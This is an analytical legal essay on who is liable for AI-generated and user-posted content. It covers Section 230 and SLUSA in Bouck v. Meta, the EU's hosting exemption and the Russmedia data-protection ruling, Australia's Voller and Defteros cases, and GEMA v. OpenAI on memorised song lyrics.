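The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), objects that Meta had no specific knowledge in any ordinary sense, and that the ruling treats platforms that use automated review worse than those that do no review. She also notes that if the advertisements were so obviously absurd, it is hard to see how the investors could reasonably have relied on them. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* criticises Seeborg for dealing too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something.

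This question matters beyond advertising because every prompt reaches a provider's computers. If receipt alone amounted to knowledge, a chatbot provider would be treated as knowing about everything its users asked for. Seeborg's reasoning does not necessarily imply this, since he relied on requests that looked fraudulent on their face. If a user asks for a post saying that a neighbour stole a bicycle, by contrast, the provider cannot tell from the request whether the accusation is true.

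The aiding-and-abetting, negligence and unjust enrichment claims survived in March. The contract claim failed because Meta's terms prohibited users from posting scams but did not commit Meta to removing them.

### Why the winning argument then sank the claim

Meta moved to dismiss *Bouck* again, this time using the investors' success against them. It relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). In 1995, Congress had made class actions for securities fraud harder to bring under federal law by requiring more detailed allegations. Lawyers responded by suing under state law, so Congress passed SLUSA. It bars large state-law class actions alleging that the defendant made a misrepresentation "in connection with" the purchase or sale of certain securities, including shares such as these.

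The parties disputed only whether the misrepresentations had the required connection with a purchase. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014), misrepresentations have that connection if they make a significant difference to someone's decision to buy or sell. The investors argued that the advertisements never mentioned China Liberal Education and had only led people into WhatsApp groups. Seeborg rejected this argument on 11 June 2026 because, by the investors' own account, they would not have joined the groups without the false endorsements, and would not have bought the shares without joining the groups.

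The investors' case was difficult whether or not Meta had made any of the false statements. If the scammers alone had made them, Section 230 protected Meta. If Meta had made some, as the investors said, the case alleged misrepresentations by the defendant. If those misrepresentations had not influenced the purchases, Meta had not caused the losses. The Northern District of California accused the investors of "trying to have it both ways".

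Judge William Orrick reached the same result on 17 July in *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, which involved two other Chinese companies and similar WhatsApp groups. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports alleged losses of nearly $30 million. WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that represented Meta, counted *Bouck* and these two cases as three consecutive victories. The investors soon filed notices of appeal, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

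The obstacle applies only to securities class actions, so it would not stop an investor suing alone or the victim of an AI-written advertisement for a fake medicine. Seeborg also left his Section 230 ruling in place and summarised it approvingly in June. But that ruling binds no other judge, and the Ninth Circuit could decide the appeals on SLUSA without discussing generated text.

Seeborg allowed the Bouck investors to try again under federal securities law. Goldman doubts that they will, because such claims are hard to plead and harder to prove against Facebook. Oranburg, in *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, takes the risk to platforms more seriously because AI-written advertisements could expose them to liability under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud.

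A private claim under Rule 10b-5 has its own test of authorship. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, just as a speech belongs to the person who delivers it and not to the speechwriter. A scammer who approves a sentence from Advantage+ Creative and pays to publish it looks like the speaker. Meta could therefore have created the sentence under Section 230 without having "made" it under Rule 10b-5. The investors' best answer would be that the tool generates and selects variations automatically, so the scammer may never have approved the version the investors saw.

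The Suddeth advisers also had permission to amend their complaint, and *Bouck* offered them an obvious model. SLUSA would not have barred their federal false endorsement claim, because it applies only to state-law claims. Instead, they dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation took place only inside encrypted WhatsApp groups, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit*. On 21 May Meta moved to dismiss the new complaint, calling the concession "fatal". Messages that scammers write to a private group are a very clear case of other people's content. That August, the judge described Meta's arguments as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

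### Whether Section 230 should protect generated text

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, said in 2023 that it was not meant to protect companies from liability for what their generative AI produces. Most scholars who have considered the question agree. The statute covers information "provided by another", and a newly composed sentence comes from the AI system itself.

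Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue the opposite for tools like Advantage+ Creative. They say the output depends on what the user types, and the tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. Courts have protected software that suggests keywords to advertisers, even when the company knew that some would use them unlawfully, and the lawyers see no reason to treat a tool that suggests whole sentences differently.

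One difference is that an advertiser using a keyword tool still writes the advertisement. A human copywriter may work in the same way for every client, but that does not mean the clients wrote the copy. If a client lied about the product, the copywriter may have a good defence in not knowing about the lie, which is a matter for the underlying law of fraud or negligence.

Other defenders of protection argue that a model learns from text that other people wrote, and that a chatbot connected to a search engine may be passing on what it found. This is persuasive when an answer faithfully reports a web page, because the injured person can identify another provider and perhaps sue them. The argument is weak when the model invents a crime, because millions of documents may have taught it how crime reports sound, but none of their writers accused the person the model named.

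There is also a practical argument for protection. Providers can't read every output before a user does, just as message boards couldn't read every post, and the threat of liability may make them block harmless answers about named people. But unlike a message board, a provider can try to prevent harm by changing the system that writes the content, and complete protection would weaken its legal reason to do so.

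Baran and colleagues worry especially about the word "creation" in *Bouck*. They would have preferred Seeborg to say only that Meta might have contributed materially to the advertisements. In their view, "contribution" suggests liability for aiding someone else's wrong, which requires knowledge, while "creation" suggests direct liability, which sometimes does not. American false advertising law, for example, does not require intent. Plaintiffs will probably argue that creation implies direct liability. But losing Section 230's protection does not settle who committed the wrong, and *Janus* shows that the answer may be different under other law.

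### From quoting to composing

Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers what a model repeats but not what it newly writes. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had proposed a more gradual version of this idea in 2023, in which a system's claim to Section 230 protection weakens as it composes more of its output. They borrowed a distinction from research on automatic summaries between *extractive* systems, which reproduce passages from a source word for word, and *abstractive* systems, which compose new wording. Many systems fall between the two, for example by quoting some passages and writing sentences to connect them.

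Suppose a local newspaper reports, "Police questioned the neighbour about the stolen bicycle but found no evidence of theft." If a chatbot asked for a summary writes that police suspect the neighbour, the summary is abstractive and its new wording adds an accusation, so the provider should lose the defence. But the chatbot could also mislead by extraction alone, if it quoted only the first eight words. Every word would be the newspaper's, but the cut would remove what made the report fair, rather like Kozinski's editor who deletes "not".

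Courts have tolerated some accidents of this kind. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search preview placed a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case listed on the same page. The Sixth Circuit protected Google because its automatic trimming and formatting had not contributed materially to anything unlawful. This defense is weaker for a summary than for a search preview, because a summary is presented as conveying the meaning of the whole source.

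Translation creates the opposite difficulty. A faithful translation of "my neighbour stole my bike" preserves the accusation, but a comparison of wording would put it at the abstractive end because every word has changed. Section 230(f)(4) lists translating among the functions of the services it covers, and in *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the appeals court in Washington protected search engines that had converted fraudulent locksmiths' location details into pins on a map. The provider should lose the defence only if the system mistranslates, for instance by turning a foreign phrase for "borrowed without asking" into "stole".

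The spectrum therefore measures how freely a system composes its wording, while the material contribution test depends on meaning. The two usually give the same result, because a system that composes freely has more chances to add something false, but meaning is the better guide when they differ.

Rewriting can mean anything from correcting a spelling to inventing a witness. Advantage+ Creative is harder to classify because improving an advertisement means making it more persuasive, and a tool can do that by rearranging true claims, using livelier adjectives or inventing a "proven system". Only comparing the prompt with the output will show which it did. Crowell advises companies to label AI-written text separately from users' text and to keep records of where each output came from. Under Section 230, the provider has the burden of proving that the harmful words came from someone else, and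 it may struggle to do so without such records.

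## Russmedia and Voller: when hosts answer for users' posts in Europe and Australia

An American website that ignores a complaint about a user's defamatory post usually keeps its Section 230 defence. The same website could easily lose its protection in the European Union, because the hosting exemption there depends on what the company knows, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains. The exemption dates from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA).

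### Whose information, and what the host knows

Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* reproduces Article 6, which covers "information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, that a hosting company stores at the user's request. The company is not liable for that information if it has no actual knowledge that it is illegal. For damages claims, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes or blocks the material. A court can order removal even from a host that owes no damages. Article 8 bars EU states from requiring hosts to search everything they store for illegal content.

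Suppose the owner of the missing bicycle posts the accusation on a local forum. The forum owes the neighbour nothing until it learns of the problem. Even a complaint may not make the illegality apparent, since the forum's staff can't tell from two conflicting accounts who took the bicycle. A complaint with a video of someone else riding it away would make the illegality much clearer.

### Neutral and active hosts

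The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allows the exemption only to hosts that remain neutral. It developed this test in *Google France* (2010), after Louis Vuitton and other trademark owners sued Google for letting advertisers buy their brand names as keywords. The Court asked whether Google's conduct was merely technical, automatic and passive, so that Google neither knew of nor controlled the material it stored. Charging for advertisements and matching keywords to searches did not make Google active. But the Court told the French judges to consider any part Google had played in drafting an advertisement's text or choosing its keywords.

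In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a cosmetics company complained that eBay's sellers were infringing its trademarks. The Court held that eBay would lose its exemption from liability for any listing it had helped to promote or whose presentation it had helped to optimise. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court decided that YouTube did not take an active role just by indexing videos and recommending them automatically. It also required knowledge of specific illegal content, so general awareness that some users upload pirated music was not enough. The earlier test seems to cover most modern platforms, since they constantly promote some posts over others, but the decisions are easier to reconcile if eBay's fault lay in helping particular sellers, while YouTube's software treated every upload alike.

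The DSA keeps the distinction in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, a company loses the exemption if its active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over, that information". The exemption also does not cover information the company itself provides.

A US court considers only the host's part in whatever makes the content unlawful, while the European test considers the host's relationship to the content as a whole. This difference matters for software that writes. If a marketplace's AI tool rewrites a seller's description to make it more attractive, *Google France* and *L'Oréal* both give a court reason to treat the marketplace as active, even if every false statement came from the seller.

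### Whether the user provides the output

To argue that it was neutral, a chatbot's provider must first show that the output is information "provided by" a user. LSE sets out the most generous argument, that users provide the output because their queries prompt it. This is reasonable when the system preserves what the user gave it, as in a faithful translation.

It is much less reasonable when the system writes the text. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) quotes an earlier paper by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who wrote that users request information through their prompts but "can hardly be said to provide this information". Hacker and colleagues also relied on *L'Oréal*. If promoting a user's listing can make a host too active, writing the text must do so more clearly.

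Lorente and Gardhouse accept this about outputs but point out that ChatGPT also stores things that users undoubtedly provide. These include prompts and "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents and can share with others. Suppose a user uploads a document accusing the neighbour of theft, and OpenAI hosts it. If the custom GPT quotes the document to a stranger, OpenAI can argue that the words are still the user's, but it can't argue this if the custom GPT adds a witness whom the document doesn't mention.

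When a chatbot's provider saves an answer in the user's chat history, it stores the answer at the user's request, but the user still didn't provide it. If the user copies the answer to Facebook, however, the user has provided the text to Facebook, which can claim the exemption as an ordinary host. Facebook and the chatbot's provider could therefore have different protection for the same words.

Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), suggest extending the exemption to chatbots as a matter of policy. Providers of generative AI would accept the DSA's duties to manage risks and receive its lighter liability in return. Bassini and Palumbo acknowledge that the output may not really be third-party content. Their proposal would spare providers from strict liability for text that none of their staff chose or read, but the exemption would work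 poorly in practice because it relies on someone noticing illegal material and asking the host to remove it. The neighbour may never see the private conversation containing the false accusation of theft, and deleting one answer does not stop the model from generating the same false accusation for the next user.

The European Commission has not settled the question. In October 2025 it told Tech Policy Press that a language model might fall under the DSA if it formed part of a designated service (*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*). In the same article, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the act's three main categories. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a label for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation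 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people using its search function at 159.1 million. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web.

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing how its service might spread illegal content or harm children. These duties concern the service as a whole and do not determine who provided a particular sentence or who must compensate the person it defames.

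The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a very large online platform, the Commission's other option, would have implied that OpenAI merely hosts what the model writes. The label probably matters less than this suggests, because the hosting exemption depends on what a company does with particular information. OpenAI could be the host of a user's uploaded document and the source of the chatbot's answer about it. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor quoted in the article, describes ChatGPT as partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something like a publisher of its own content.

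### The false advertisement on Publi24

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Publi24, a Romanian classifieds website, falsely saying that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs used without her consent. The website's owner, Russmedia Digital, took the advertisement down within an hour of her request, according to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case. By then it had appeared on other websites, where it remained.

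The woman sued for harm to her reputation and privacy, and for breaches of data protection law. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A higher court ruled for Russmedia because it was only a host. A third court then asked the Court of Justice how the hosting exemption relates to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, answered on 2 December 2025.

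The GDPR places most of its duties on controllers, those who decide why and how to process personal data. Putting someone's details on a web page is processing. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) summarises the central holding that a marketplace can be a joint controller with the user who posts unlawful content. This may seem odd, because Russmedia did not write the advertisement or wish to humiliate the woman.

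Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains the Court's reasoning. A controller must influence the processing for its own purposes. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial benefit, and its terms of use let it copy, modify and distribute them and pass them to partners. It also helped determine the means of publication by supplying the website, deciding how advertisements appeared and allowing people to post anonymously. The Court did not require joint controllers to make decisions together or to bear equal responsibility.

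Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the victim can still recover the whole loss from any controller responsible for it. That controller may then claim against the other controllers for their shares. This right is nearly worthless to a company in Russmedia's position, because it let the advertiser post anonymously.

The Court's ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), requires a marketplace to check advertisements before publishing them. It must identify those containing "sensitive data", which includes information about health, religion and sex life. A false claim about someone's sex life also counts. The marketplace must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that this person explicitly consented or that another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures to stop others from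 copying such advertisements.

Russmedia's quick removal of the advertisement therefore came too late to satisfy the GDPR. The hosting exemption could not excuse the company either, because the E-Commerce Directive excluded matters covered by data protection law. Woods notes that the exemption may still apply to claims under other laws. A marketplace could have a defence to the woman's claim for damage to her reputation but none to her data protection claim over the same text. The DSA's wording is slightly different, as it operates "without prejudice" to the GDPR. In *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, Linklaters expects the same result under the DSA, while Woods considers the point open.

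### How far Russmedia reaches

Michael FitzGerald collects the early reactions in Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025). Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who directs platform regulation work at Stanford, said the Court might have "casually dismantled 80% of the DSA". She worries that because nearly every post about a person contains personal data, lawyers can turn a defamation claim into a data protection claim and avoid the exemption.

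FitzGerald also thinks the Court misused Russmedia's terms. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had proposed treating the company as a controller for some activities and, for others, as a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf. He had said judges should look at what a company does and ignore rights it never exercises. There was no evidence Russmedia had passed the advertisement to anyone. FitzGerald's criticism is persuasive because many websites have similar terms, although the Court had other grounds for its conclusion.

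The checks are hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring, because a marketplace can hardly find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without examining the rest. The Court said only that its requirements were not general monitoring, and LexBlog describes the Court's treatment of the exemption as "almost in passing". Woods adds that checking advertisements in advance might give a marketplace enough knowledge or control to make it an active host, in which case it would lose the exemption for other claims. Marketplaces would then have the same reason to avoid checking content that American message boards had after the Prodigy ruling.

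Others see less of a change. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* says that the judgment combines established principles, though with large practical consequences. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, whom FitzGerald cites, suggest confining the judgment to cases like this one, involving sensitive data and intentionally harmful sexual content. That limit fits the checks fairly well, since the Court tied them to sensitive data, but it fits the ruling on the exemption less well, because the Court's reason for setting the exemption aside would apply to any GDPR duty and any kind of host.

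The judgment does not exactly fit the accused neighbour's case. An allegation of bicycle theft is personal data, but it is not in the GDPR's sensitive categories, and data about crimes has separate rules. A private answer to one user is also very different from an advertisement on an open website. But the reasoning about purposes may fit a chatbot's provider quite well. Lorente and Gardhouse report that OpenAI's terms let it use prompts and outputs to develop new services unless the user opts out, so OpenAI has its own purpose for the data. The provider also designed the system that processes the neighbour's name. A Dutch court has already applied data protection law to Grok's images.

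### Inviting comments and linking to an article

Australia's leading case on hosts' liability for users' posts concerned Facebook comments. Fairfax Media and two other companies used their public Facebook pages to post news stories about Dylan Voller, whose treatment in youth detention had become a national scandal. Members of the public added comments that Voller considered defamatory, and he sued the media companies instead of the commenters.

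The companies argued that they had not published the comments, because they had not known about them or intended to communicate them. On 8 September 2021 the High Court of Australia rejected this argument by five votes to two, as Nagy, Russell and colleagues report in *Who's paying the toll for online trolls*. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Defamation law for the digital age* explains that the companies became publishers by creating the pages and posting stories there, which encouraged and helped people to comment. Anyone who voluntarily takes part in a communication is a publisher of it, even without knowing its contents.

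Justice Steward, one of the dissenters, would have held the companies responsible only for comments that their posts had procured or provoked. His test is closer to the "specific encouragement" standard in *Accusearch*. Under the majority's approach, Nik Richie of thedirty.com would clearly be a publisher.

The High Court decided only whether the companies had published the comments, so the companies could still raise defences. Several Australian jurisdictions, beginning with New South Wales in 2024, have added a defence for online intermediaries that deal promptly with complaints. The author of the material cannot use it, so a chatbot's provider that wanted this defence would have to persuade a court that someone else wrote the answer.

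In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), the High Court held, again by five to two, that Google had not published a newspaper article by linking to it in search results for George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer. The old article was about criminal charges that prosecutors had later dropped. The lower courts had treated Google as a publisher and awarded Defteros $40,000. The High Court found that Google had helped people find the article but had not taken part in communicating its contents. Google had not encouraged the newspaper to write the article or enticed anyone to click on the link.

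The provider of a chatbot that gives a user only a link could rely on *Defteros*. If the chatbot restates the article's allegation in its own words, the comparison with a link fails, because the user learns the allegation without opening the article. The provider would then have a more direct role than the media companies in *Voller*, which had only given other people a place to comment.

### Four triggers compared

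The American, European and Australian tests would treat the advertisement on Publi24 quite differently:

| Test | What triggers responsibility | Russmedia's position |
|---|---|---|
| US material contribution | Helping to make the content unlawful | Probably protected, because the user supplied the falsehood |
| EU hosting exemption | Taking an active role, or failing to act on knowledge of illegality | Probably protected, because it removed the advertisement within an hour |
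| EU data protection | Helping to decide why and how to process personal data | A joint controller, with duties before publication |
| Australian defamation law | Taking part voluntarily in publication | Probably a publisher, unless a defence applies |

The first result matches *Carafano*, which also concerned a false sexual profile. Unlike Carafano, the woman in Romania could use data protection law to get around the host's exemption.

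A host that fails either of the first two tests only loses a protection from liability, whereas a finding that it is a controller or a publisher establishes part of the claim against it.

The tests differ much less when a chatbot answers an innocent question about a neighbour by inventing a theft. The provider's system, not the user, added the unlawful element. The system also processed false data about a named person and communicated the accusation to someone who did not know of it. The neighbour therefore has a strong argument on the point each test covers.

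The laws differ again when the chatbot only corrects the spelling of the user's accusation against the neighbour and shows the result to nobody else. Section 230 should still protect the provider. The European hosting exemption is less certain to apply, because the correction arguably improves the post's presentation. European data protection duties could also apply, whoever chose the words. In Australia the neighbour would probably have no defamation claim yet, because only the user has read the accusation.

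## GEMA v. OpenAI: who performs the act when a prompt produces an unlawful copy

Copyright infringement, unlike defamation, does not require an audience. If a chatbot writes out the lyrics of a protected song for a single user, the copy may be unlawful, and a court has to decide whether the user or the provider made it.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the provider, rather than the user, had performed the unlawful act when prompts produced copies of song lyrics. GEMA, the society that manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI's American and Irish companies. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" ("Breathless"), Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and a children's song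 about a Christmas bakery.

### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" and followed up by asking for the chorus, the first verse or the second. They put some questions to the ordinary chatbot running GPT-4 and others to custom agents they had set up on GPT-4o. They switched off web search in the agents, so the agents could not have looked up the lyrics online while answering. Their instructions to the agents described the agents as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

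ChatGPT's versions contained mistakes, but the judges found the songs clearly recognisable. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, but it denied that its models had stored them. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the weights contained enough information to reproduce them. They reasoned that texts of that length and complexity do not appear by chance in reply to a short question. They treated the memorised lyrics inside the models as one set of unlawful copies and the outputs as another.

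OpenAI argued that the mistakes in the outputs were hallucinations, so the outputs were not reproductions. Although invented content worsens a provider's position in a defamation case, it can help in a copyright case, because a text that departs far enough from the original no longer infringes. These outputs were still too close to the originals for that defense to work.

### "The user makes the copy"

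OpenAI mainly argued about the outputs that the user alone makes the copy, because the prompt starts an automatic process and largely determines what it produces. It described the user as directing the work and the model as only an aid. OpenAI added that it cannot know what an answer will contain until the system has generated it.

Who made the copies could affect whether they were lawful, as well as whom GEMA could sue. German law lets a natural person make some copies for private use, but a company can't claim that exception. If users had made these copies, many might have been lawful, and GEMA might have had nobody to sue over them.

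OpenAI also said that GEMA had provoked the outputs by trying its prompts repeatedly and by casting the agents as lyrics experts. To show what a determined user can do, OpenAI gave the court a riddle of thirteen questions whose one-word answers ChatGPT had to join into a sentence. The answers included another word for "out of breath", the product of six times six, and the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, which is also a German word for "new". Together they formed lines from "Atemlos" and a second song in the case, "36 Grad".

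The judges agreed that users can provoke outputs, but thought the riddle supported GEMA. The riddle needed thirteen carefully chosen clues, none about a song, to assemble four short lines, two from each chorus, whereas GEMA had obtained recognisable lyrics by asking for them.

### Control over the act

To decide who made a copy, German courts borrow the criminal-law rules on perpetrators and accomplices. They treat the person who technically brings about the copy as its maker. They also ask who had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, which in criminal law means control over how the offence unfolds.

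The judges found that OpenAI had this control. It ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data and trained the models on them, and was responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation. GEMA's prompts were simple and did not dictate any content, so the models supplied the words. The judges did not think that starting the process with a prompt made the user the one who copied the lyrics.

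The judges contrasted ChatGPT with an internet radio recorder, a service that records broadcasts for its customers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the customer as the maker of those recordings. The recorder contributes no music, whereas ChatGPT supplied the lyrics from its own model. The judges also distinguished ChatGPT from online marketplaces, which are not responsible for how sellers compose their listings. A Munich court has since considered a related question under German law on false statements, whose statement an answer is, in a case about Google.

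The court found that OpenAI had also infringed the right to make a work available to the public, which covers offering a work for people to retrieve, whether or not anyone does. On that reasoning, OpenAI infringed as soon as the public could get the lyrics by asking a simple question, before any user typed one. OpenAI asked for the more lenient treatment that courts give search engines and platforms. The judges replied that those rules are for intermediaries who assist someone else's infringement, and that OpenAI had infringed directly. They said OpenAI would have lost even under those rules, because it played a central part, acted for profit and had known about memorisation since at least 2021.

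The weak point in this reasoning is that the user chose the song. Someone who asks for the words of "Atemlos" wants what the system produces, and probably knows that somebody owns the rights. But choosing the song does not necessarily make the user the one who copies it, just as a customer who orders a pirated book chooses the title but does not print the book.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose its related revenue so that GEMA could calculate damages. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT's attribution of the garbled versions to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

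### From a title to the whole text

The judges left OpenAI one opening. They wrote that a provider *might* lose control over the act to a user who provokes the output. An editor's headnote to the published judgment puts this more firmly, stating that control *can* pass to the user. Since GEMA's prompts were simple, the judges had no need to define provocation. Their answer is therefore clear for some prompts and missing for others:

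| Prompt | What the user supplies | Who makes the copy, under the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "What are the lyrics of 'Atemlos'?" | The title | The provider |
| The same question, put to an agent whose instructions call it a lyrics expert | The title and a role | The provider, though the judges did not discuss the role when they explained control |
| A request worded to get round a refusal | The title and a trick | No answer |
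| The first line, followed by "continue" | A little of the text | No answer |
| The thirteen-question riddle | Nearly every word, as clues | Probably the user, but the judges did not rule on it |
| Almost the whole song, with a request to correct the spelling | Nearly all of the text | Probably the user, but the judges did not rule on it |

For the cases in the middle of the table, "provoking" an output could mean supplying its content or manipulating the system into producing it. The judges could treat these as one idea because both descriptions fit the riddle and neither fits GEMA's questions. A user who tricks the system past a refusal manipulates it heavily but supplies none of the lyrics. OpenAI could say that it had tried to prevent this answer and that the user overcame its efforts. GEMA could reply that no trick would work on a model that had not memorised the song. German law allows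 for joint perpetrators, so a court might not have to choose between OpenAI and the user.

A user who types the first line of a song and asks for the rest supplies some content but hardly manipulates the model. A court could treat each part of the output separately, as American courts do under Section 230. The model produced the lines after the first, so the Munich judges' reasons for holding OpenAI responsible apply almost fully to those lines.

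If the user pastes in nearly the whole song, the system mostly preserves what it received and starts to resemble the radio recorder. OpenAI would still keep a copy on its servers in the user's chat history, but it could plausibly claim the EU's hosting exemption for text the user uploaded. Chinese courts have dealt with users who upload protected images of the superhero Ultraman.

Persistence is harder to place on this scale. Suppose a user asks the plain question ten thousand times and gets the lyrics once. The user has supplied no content and used no trick, but has made a great effort to get the result. That single success would be good evidence that the model had memorised the song, but poor evidence that ordinary users receive copies. GEMA avoided this problem because it had obtained further outputs for all nine songs with similarly simple prompts.

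### The appeal

The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court (6 U 3662/25 e). In the meantime, the judgment allows GEMA to enforce the two bans on copying if it puts up security of €200,000 for each. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the Court of Justice that raises related questions about how to interpret EU copyright law. An answer from that court would bind the German judges.

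GEMA has since won again in the same court, this time against Suno, whose software composes music from a short description. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported at the end of July that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four infringements involving six sample songs, including infringement through the outputs. The article also notes that an English court, in Getty's case against Stability AI, had rejected the idea that a model contains copies of its training data.

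If the appeal judges in Munich agreed with the English view, GEMA could lose its claim about the models and still win on the outputs, because a song on a user's screen is a copy whatever form it took inside the model. But the judges would need to explain OpenAI's control somewhat differently, since the first judgment relied partly on memorisation.

### Who pressed the button

American copyright law deals with the same problem through the rule of *volitional conduct*. A person infringes directly only if their own conduct causes the copy, and owning the machine that produces it is not enough. The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), about the cable company Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Television and film companies sued Cablevision for making the recordings. The Second Circuit decided that the customers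 had made them because they had pressed the button, as Goldman explains in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

The Second Circuit compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. The shop does the copying if an employee makes copies on request, but the customer does it if a machine automatically obeys the customer's command.

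OpenAI can plausibly compare ChatGPT to a photocopier, because it responds automatically and no employee looks at the request. But a photocopier's user supplies the page, and Cablevision's customers recorded what a channel was broadcasting. The Second Circuit observed that Cablevision had less control over these recordings than over its video-on-demand service, for which it chose the individual programmes. A chatbot that reproduces memorised lyrics is more like video on demand, although OpenAI did not set out to offer lyrics and has called memorisation a rare bug.

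The American rule could therefore lead to the same result as the German one, but by different reasoning. Under *Cartoon Network*, a court starts with the person who gives the command and asks whether the company did anything more, whereas the Munich judges started with the company that shaped the content and asked whether the user had taken over.

### Contrived prompts in the New York Times case

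The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached many examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles almost word for word. OpenAI complained that these examples were contrived. It said someone working for the newspaper had made tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, and often gave ChatGPT long passages from the articles it was supposed to reproduce.

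That complaint combines persistence, trickery and partial text, and the Munich judgment does not settle any of them. The complaint supports an argument that the person prompting caused the copy. It also suggests that ordinary readers do not use ChatGPT this way, which mattered because the newspaper was trying to hold OpenAI responsible for its users' infringements as well as its own.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the claim about users to continue. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes his finding that the newspaper's examples, together with "widely publicized" cases, supported a plausible inference that users had infringed. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) explains that in December he also let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue claims about outputs. Both rulings decided only that the allegations were plausible enough to proceed,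 not whether users commonly obtain articles this way or who makes the copy when they do.

### Cox v. Sony

The claim about users' infringements did not last. On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet access provider, because its customers were sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them.

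Before *Cox*, many courts held a company liable for someone else's infringement if it knew of the infringement and contributed materially to it. (This "material contribution" test is unrelated to the Section 230 test of the same name.) Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority opinion apparently rejected that standard. A provider must now have intended people to use its service for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

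Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to make a provider liable. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) cited several of its own decisions for this point, the earliest from 1911. One from 1984 concerned Sony's video recorder, which people could use to copy films unlawfully but also to record a programme and watch it later.

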